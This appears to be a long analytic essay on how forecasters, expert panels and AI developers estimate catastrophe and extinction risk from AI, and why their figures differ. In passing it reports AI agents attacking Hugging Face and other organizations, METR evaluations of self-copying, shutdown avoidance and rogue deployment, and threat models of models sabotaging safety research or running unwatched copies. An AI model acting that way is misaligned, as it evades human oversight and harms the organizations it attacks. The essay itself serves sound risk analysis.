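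AI systems' estimates, like people's, also depend on the question. The systems in the forecasting project that Harford described gave a lower figure when asked about mass deaths by 2050.

To test whether the 241 models were making a judgement or repeating published estimates, Kauk suggests training a model on text with all those estimates removed, then asking it the same question. If its answer is no longer about 10%, the 241 models were mostly repeating what people had written.

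## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A researcher can answer a survey question about extinction in seconds and loses nothing by answering carelessly. Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to get more considered estimates by giving people months to think, opponents to argue with, and money for accuracy, normally paid once the outcome is known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained that this works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that can stand in for the final outcome. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament designed to get around this problem.

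### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. The Irish Times took its superforecaster figures of 2.1% and 0.38% from this tournament. In four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

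The second bonus is reciprocal scoring, which the institute used for questions about the years after 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5%, then guesses that the superforecasters will say 1% and the experts 4%. If their medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%, her score depends on how close her two guesses came, not on her own 5%. The hope is that the people who work hardest on a question are also best at predicting what other hard-working people will conclude. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites evidence that people who score well this way also forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether that extends to long-range ones.

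These were the median probabilities for AI. Here, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
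| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. The two groups' estimates were much closer for nuclear war.

Neither event is the same as loss of control. An AI takeover that left a million people alive would not count as extinction, and one that left everyone alive would not count as a catastrophe either. The difference matters because some of the sceptics' main arguments were about how hard it is to kill everybody. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. That is a decent argument against extinction, but it hardly applies to permanent disempowerment.

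Members of each group also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Even without the superforecasters who answered exactly zero, the highest answer on extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. The institute's answer-format experiment included only members of the public, so it's unclear how much the percentage format affected either group.

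An outsider has some reason to trust the superforecasters more. They did better at reciprocal scoring, and in both groups the people with the highest scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters owed their lead to being better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members talk to each other a lot. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

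A more basic problem is that many people assume others think roughly as they do. A forecaster who assumes this will score well if her own view lies near the two medians and badly if it lies far above them, whatever the true risk is. She could therefore be right about AI and still look like a poor forecaster because she misjudged what her fellow forecasters believed.

The experts' forecasts are no safer to rely on, because the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI. The dropout rate was also higher among experts (51%) than among superforecasters (19%). A reader of the announcement suggests that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually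 open to strange ideas.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). Yet when the institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Perhaps they thought other people were already spending more on nuclear risk.

### Four months of argument

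Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the institute had offered money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He also said that most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because he found it hard to identify the assumptions behind the disagreement in comment threads.

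The organizers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon embarrass them. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

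The second observation fits the explanation well enough, but the first also fits at least one other. Someone who thinks the danger comes from systems far more capable than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. So the pattern alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is indulging herself or applying a theory, right or wrong, about machines that don't exist yet.

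### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that then happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

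| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

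The experts did better than the superforecasters, though four related questions can't establish by how much. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which favours the experts by roughly 60 to one. But the results were not independent, since whatever makes AI better at one kind of problem usually makes it better at others. At the other extreme, if an Olympiad gold guaranteed the three test scores, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%, which favours the experts by less than four to one. The right ratio is presumably somewhere in between.

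Overall, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters on questions in their own field, partly because both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

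In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Specialists may expect a lot from their own field, whatever it is. If so, the experts' better record on AI is weaker evidence of insight than the table suggests.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the worst 3% of participants would. Individual forecasters could not beat two trivial rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or to assume that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

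The forecasters' tie with the trivial rules is weak evidence of whether they had any skill, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts that nothing will happen scores well on such questions. Suppose each of ten unrelated events has a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who knows this and says 5% each time has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 per question. The rule that always says zero has an expected score of 0.05, which is barely worse. About 60% of the time, none of the ten events happens, and the rule scores better than the forecaster who knew the true chances. Still, on these questions, nobody gained much by asking one of the forecasters instead of drawing a line through past data.

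Early accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on the risk of catastrophe or extinction by 2100, from AI or anything else. It therefore didn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, which the institute had also hoped to learn. Weighting people by their tested performance, as Cooke does, would have barely changed the tournament's estimate of the risk.

Other forecasting records don't settle the matter either. A reader of the tournament's announcement points out that several of the strongest performers in a separate 2023 contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and the combined forecasts of the website Metaculus, put AI risk higher than the typical superforecaster does. He adds that the sample is tiny and that he noticed the pattern partly because he agrees with them.

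### Does faster progress mean more danger?

The superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone, but they were wrong about how fast it would improve. That error may have made their estimates of the risk too low, which would be a reason to correct them upwards.

The institute's follow-up survey allows a rough check. It asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence was roughly cheap AI that can replace human labour entirely. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% with it. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%.

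The formula from the beginning multiplies the chance that somebody builds such AI by the chance of catastrophe if they do. If extinction can only come by that route, the superforecasters' estimates imply about a 22.5% chance of general AI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%), though this is approximate because medians don't have to divide neatly. If general AI were certain by 2070, their risk estimate would rise to 1%, which is still half of what the experts gave without assuming that general AI arrives. Disagreement about when capable AI arrives accounts for a small part of the gap between the groups. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after that, and scores on mathematics problems don't help much to resolve it.

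There are two reasons to raise the second factor as well. First, if capable AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, so the same technology may be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2065. Second, the superforecasters may expect a safe outcome for the same reasons they expect slow progress. Someone who thinks the world rarely changes quickly will doubt both that AI will win a gold medal soon and that it could overturn human control within a few decades. If the gold medal is evidence against that belief, it is a reason to doubt both forecasts.

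A sceptic can reply that AI systems are now far more capable than she expected but have not caused a catastrophe, so a given level of ability must be less dangerous than people feared. That argument was stronger before the summer of 2026, and it applies only to abilities that systems already have.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports, after conversations with the institute's staff, that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Some specialists see no real anomaly, because AI abilities rise together and several years of misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method of starting from how often things have happened and adjusting a little fails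 for AI, while reasoning from a big idea such as "more computing power makes better AI" works. If they are right, outsiders should be somewhat more willing to listen to theoretical arguments about AI. That would not make any particular argument about extinction correct, because a big idea that is right about test scores can still be wrong about motives.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

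In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work together for eight weeks. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The aim was to find out why the two sides disagree. The project can't show how common either view is, because the organizers picked people for their disagreement.

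At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions explained little of this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

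The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and both sides could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain the result.

Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. An invented example shows why this is hard. Carla, who is worried, puts the risk at 20%, while Sam, a sceptic, puts it at 1%. The proposed crux is whether AI will have shown some dangerous ability by 2030.

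| | Chance that the ability appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 60% | 24% | 14% |
| Sam | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |

Each row is consistent with the person's present view. For Carla, 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14 = 20, and for Sam, 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so they are now 19 points apart. If the ability appears, both become more worried and the gap grows to 21 points; otherwise it shrinks to 13.5. On average, both expect the gap to narrow, Carla to 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 13.5 = 18 points and Sam, who thinks the ability unlikely, to 15.

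But this depends on their different forecasts for 2030. If Carla and Sam agreed on how likely the ability was, each would expect the gap to stay at exactly 19 points on average, however much the answer moved them. Two people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, which leaves few questions that they could expect to bring them closer.

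The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many of the abilities people argue about in public were poor cruxes.

The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them. The worried participants cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. In the spring of 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not keep a large one going. This is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for, though it isn't clear that it qualifies. It would be interesting to ask the same eleven people again.

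The sceptics and the worried participants both expect powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Whether AI will turn out badly accounts for only part of their disagreement. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the worried participants gave 40%.

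The two groups differ most on timing. The worried participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. This gap is odd given how similar their forecasts of powerful AI are. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities matter as well as intelligence, and that a long tail of tasks will still need people. That could explain a delay of some decades, but four centuries is harder to explain, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that the sceptics' timeline needs more research.

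This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in arguments with many steps, and events before 2030 are unlikely to settle how much weight such arguments deserve. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably side with the sceptics on this point, and Carlsmith, whose case has six premises, accepts at least that such arguments deserve caution.

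For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Giving weight to peers' views may be quite rational, since a respected colleague usually changes her mind for a reason. But it means that experts who agree may partly be following each other, so an outsider should be wary of relying on how many experts hold a view.

The label "sceptic" is also a bit misleading, because many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

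### The panel's current figures

All these forecasts are from 2022 and 2023. The institute collects newer ones through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which every month surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts.

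About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from how unsure each expert is, and the rest comes from how far apart their central guesses are. The spread of the central guesses therefore shows only about half of the uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2040 and another expects it in 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100, and the variance between the two central dates is also 100, for a total of 200.

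The panel most recently answered questions about catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

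| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both figures for 2100 are lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The estimates under the rapid scenario match those experts' 5% by 2050 and exceed their 0.35% by 2030. These comparisons don't show that experts have become more or less worried, because the panel is a different and much larger group, and the tournament drew heavily on the effective altruism community.

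In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI and the rest to other causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

The forecast most likely to reach a headline covers much smaller events. The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. The most common expectation was an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. An event could meet this threshold with the death toll of a bad train crash, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and it needn't involve any loss of control.

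Forecasts split by scenario are more helpful to an outsider than a single number. People who disagree about the overall p(doom) may disagree about how fast AI will improve, how dangerous it will be, or both. Conditional forecasts separate these two questions. They also let a reader apply her own view of progress. If she thinks the rapid scenario has a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, ignoring anything in between, the panel's figures imply a risk by 2100 of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4%. If METR's findings at Anthropic lead her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the implied risk becomes 6.8%. She will know roughly which row applies by 2030, long before anyone can check the forecast for 2100.

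She should probably adjust the panel's estimate of the chance of rapid progress before using it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute also had to revise its first report on the panel. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the problem was how it had presented a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgement.

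Conditional forecasts can reflect correlation rather than causation, which Astral Codex Ten explains with an election. The chance of a bad economy may be higher if the opposition wins, but perhaps only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, a world where AI progresses rapidly may also be one where companies are racing and governments have decided not to interfere. Some of the difference between 2% and 10% could come from the racing and the inaction, so a government that slowed AI down could not count on cutting the risk from 10% to 2%.

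The forecasts also include what the experts expect people to do about the danger. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. These expectations partly support the comment on Hanania's article about optimists who are counting on governments to act.

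In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical of fast AI progress than experts were, but that difference is no longer clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the eighth wave, reports median dates for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

A tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The higher forecast is compatible with a 10% risk of mass death in the rapid scenario, because an outcome with a one-in-ten chance barely moves a median. Both waves closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging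 Face in July, so neither shows whether the attack changed the experts' views.

Future waves may rely less on people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. An AI system can work through a thousand combinations of conditions for a few dollars, while a team of superforecasters would need weeks for one. But when the institute tested such systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have also underestimated AI progress, just as human forecasters have.

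## Developers' personal estimates and official risk assessments

Panellists and tournament forecasters work mostly from public information. The people who build AI see more, and in the autumn of 2026 several of them said publicly how worried they were. Their employers express far less concern in their published risk assessments. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low". Less than two months later, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These statements can both be true because they are about different systems.

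### Who said what

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts started the public argument, but they seem to contain no probability estimate. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces the first post, which had drawn 169 million views within a week. The claim that caused the most alarm, that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, describes what Coxon's colleagues believe, and "could" fits a chance of 1% or 50%. The Korea Times credits Coxon with a 10% estimate that other outlets attribute to Hubinger. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

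In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger explained his number by saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising such systems, gave no percentage but added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years".

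Palisade Research, a nonprofit, collected more estimates in its video interviews. It recorded 22 and had published 12, according to smartmania.cz. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

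| Person | Event | Period, if reported | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |

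It makes no sense to average these estimates. Irving's coin toss, for instance, might cover the next ten years or the next thousand. Other insiders make conditional claims. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment methods, and that most people "could die" in that case. He is more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths, and his forecast doesn't include how likely anyone is to build such a system without better methods.

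Amodei's newer statements are more specific than his 25% estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He describes a persistent botnet, a network of computers that an attacker secretly controls, and damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If nobody could dislodge the swarm, this would be loss of control, though far short of extinction. Everyone will know by September 2027 whether it has happened, which is an advantage over most statements of p(doom). But Amodei says only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. Adding a probability would have made this a much better forecast.

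In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make them "very small". This need not contradict his earlier estimate of 25%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of things going really badly is 2% if people develop AI carefully and 40% if they don't, and that there is a 40% chance they will be careful. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40%, or about 25%, even though people could reduce it to 2% by being careful.

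Far more employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. A copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. The total later passed 1,200.

The letter asks the US government to support the development of "technical and governance tools" that could pace automated AI research, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The L.A. Times overstates the request when it describes the letter as urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. Someone who puts the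 risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign the letter as a precaution.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, draws a stronger conclusion, that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what comes next. The expectation is there in the letter, and METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed bears it out. The terror is harder to find in such careful wording. About a quarter of the signatories on the July list withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected to pay a price for signing, though plenty of people just dislike appearing on public lists.

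A shorter statement from 2023, whose signatories included Amodei and Sam Altman, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability either.

Some equally experienced people disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get most of their information through AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. JLW Newsletter (2026) gives LeCun's probability of catastrophe, at second hand, as less than 0.01%, and puts Hinton's at 10–20% and Bengio's at about 20%. If these figures are right, LeCun's estimate is at most a thousandth of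 either of the others, so scientific distinction is not much help in deciding whom to believe.

### What a risk rating covers

When Anthropic calls the risk from a model "very low", it is judging whether that model, used with the company's present safeguards, could cause a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody gave it. The company starts with ways this might happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or starting copies of itself that nobody is watching. For each, the company asks whether the model could do it, whether it would be inclined to, and whether anybody would notice in time. METR examined claims of all three kinds in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Weeks of public use without a disaster also count as evidence.

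The answers then have to become a word, and no formula does that. But invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose that over a year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1 in 100 chance that it has the ability to carry it out, and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards miss it. If each chance assumes the ones before it, the risk is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.

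If the next model certainly has the ability but is otherwise the same, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. A rating that depends on a model's incompetence can therefore get much worse from one model to the next, even if the new model is no more inclined to do harm and the monitoring is just as good. A rating that depends on good monitoring is less vulnerable to this, as long as the model can't defeat the monitoring. How long a "very low" rating is likely to last therefore depends on which part of the argument keeps it low.

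Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about two months after Opus 5, rates the misalignment risk "low" instead of "very low". The company may have concluded that the new model was more dangerous. It had also learned over the summer that its models had attacked real organizations, which could have made it less sure of its methods even if the new model was no more dangerous. Or it may have worded the rating differently. Readers can't tell how much the estimated risk changed, if at all, because people use such words for very different probabilities.

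OpenAI's best-known rating for GPT-6 Astra comes from *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes what a model can do. OpenAI still released Astra, but limited who could use its most powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so comparing the two ratings doesn't show which company has the more dangerous model.

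Hubinger made both of the judgements that seem to clash in the same public exchange. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about extinction, agrees that current systems don't pose that danger. He told AFP, in a report carried by Prothom Alo (*Doomsday tech*), that human misuse is the larger risk for the next year or two. Anthropic as a company also worries about later systems, acknowledging in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors "might increase the risks of humans losing control".

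A small risk now can add up to a large one over ten years if it keeps growing. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. By the tenth year it is 5.12%, and the chance that it happens at some point in the decade is

1 − (0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9996 × … × 0.9488) ≈ 9.9%.

That is close to Hubinger's figure, though most people would call this year's risk "low". About half of the total falls in the last year. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, the ten-year total would be only 0.1%.

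Someone who accepts both the rating and the 10% must therefore expect that the rated risk will rise, that the ratings will become wrong, or that somebody will build a dangerous system without rating it honestly. If developers still rate far more capable models "very low" in 2031, and examiners with full access agree, Hubinger should lower his estimate. This check may not be possible if examiners lose access. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute.

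### Who gains from a warning

Much of the public doubted that the warnings were honest. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed the draft document that begins a US share offering, and Axios wrote that the offering could value the company at $2 trillion. Sceptics argued that saying AI might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. They also argued that big companies want rules that only big companies can afford to follow. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in RMF24's *Szef Anthropic ostrzega świat*, accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source development and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

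Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated frontier AI when Amodei published his call to slow down. If every company slowed by the same amount, those two would keep their lead.

But frightening people is a risky way to sell shares, because a company that convinces the US government that its product is extremely dangerous may not be allowed to sell it. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the warnings of 2026 with a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, which Anthropic's investors probably don't want. Officials had already acted on worries about dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay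 the full release of GPT-5.6.

Developers also have motives to sound reassuring. If a company writes that its product may kill people, any future plaintiff can quote it. Customers may choose a rival that sounds calmer. Employees who hold shares lose money if a warning leads to a ban, and those who criticize colleagues have to keep working with them. A warning can also harm the reputation of the person who gives it. Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview about the beliefs of people in Silicon Valley describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label there, although this seems to affect safety researchers less than others.

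The two sets of motives would produce different gaps between what people say in public and in private. If the warnings are mostly advertising, people should sound more worried in public. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and are more afraid in private. Axios' reporters say that the dozens of insiders they talked with over several months sounded "increasingly spooked". Neither account is proof, since Coxon was making a case and the insiders knew they were talking to reporters. The AI Impacts survey is a better test because its respondents could not promote any shares by answering. Its median of 10% shows that fear of this kind is common among AI researchers, whether or not the warnings also serve Anthropic's marketing.

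The timing of Amodei's warnings also counts against the theory that they are advertising. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* points out that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic caught up, and after Anthropic took the lead. If he had wanted to freeze the race to protect his position, he would have waited until he was winning. Even so, a company can believe something for years and emphasize it more once doing so becomes profitable.

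People who play down the danger have motives too. LeCun spent years at Meta, which gave away many of its models and would have been hurt by rules against doing so. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind saying that people should be suspicious of what she says, because the lab pays her. That is good advice about anyone in her position. But if motives can lead people either to exaggerate the danger or to play it down, and nobody can measure those motives, they are a reason to give all such statements less weight and a poor reason to believe the opposite of what someone says.

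### Who joins and who leaves

Even if every insider is sincere, the views of a company's staff depend on whom it hires and who stays. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, so they were presumably worried about AI before they saw any private model. Coxon describes the company's outlook as a belief that "no one else will act responsibly", so it has to build the technology itself. Someone who finds that idea silly would probably work elsewhere, and someone who thinks AI development is indefensible wouldn't apply. Anthropic therefore selects for people who hold an unusual combination of views, that AI is very dangerous and that they should be building it.

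Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" may be evidence that the danger becomes clearer the closer one gets, but it could also reflect who joined early. At a company founded partly out of concern for safety, senior staff are often the ones who joined earliest, when there was less money to be made and strong belief in the mission was a common reason to join. They could therefore be more concerned than junior staff even if they learned nothing about the danger as they became more senior. A company could quickly test the two explanations by surveying employees about what they believed when they joined and what they believe now.

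Departures also change which opinions are represented among a lab's staff. Nanda says he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk directly. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's series, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will seem calmer than the evidence warrants. Safety teams, however, will seem too frightened if their least worried members find the teams tiresome and move to product teams.

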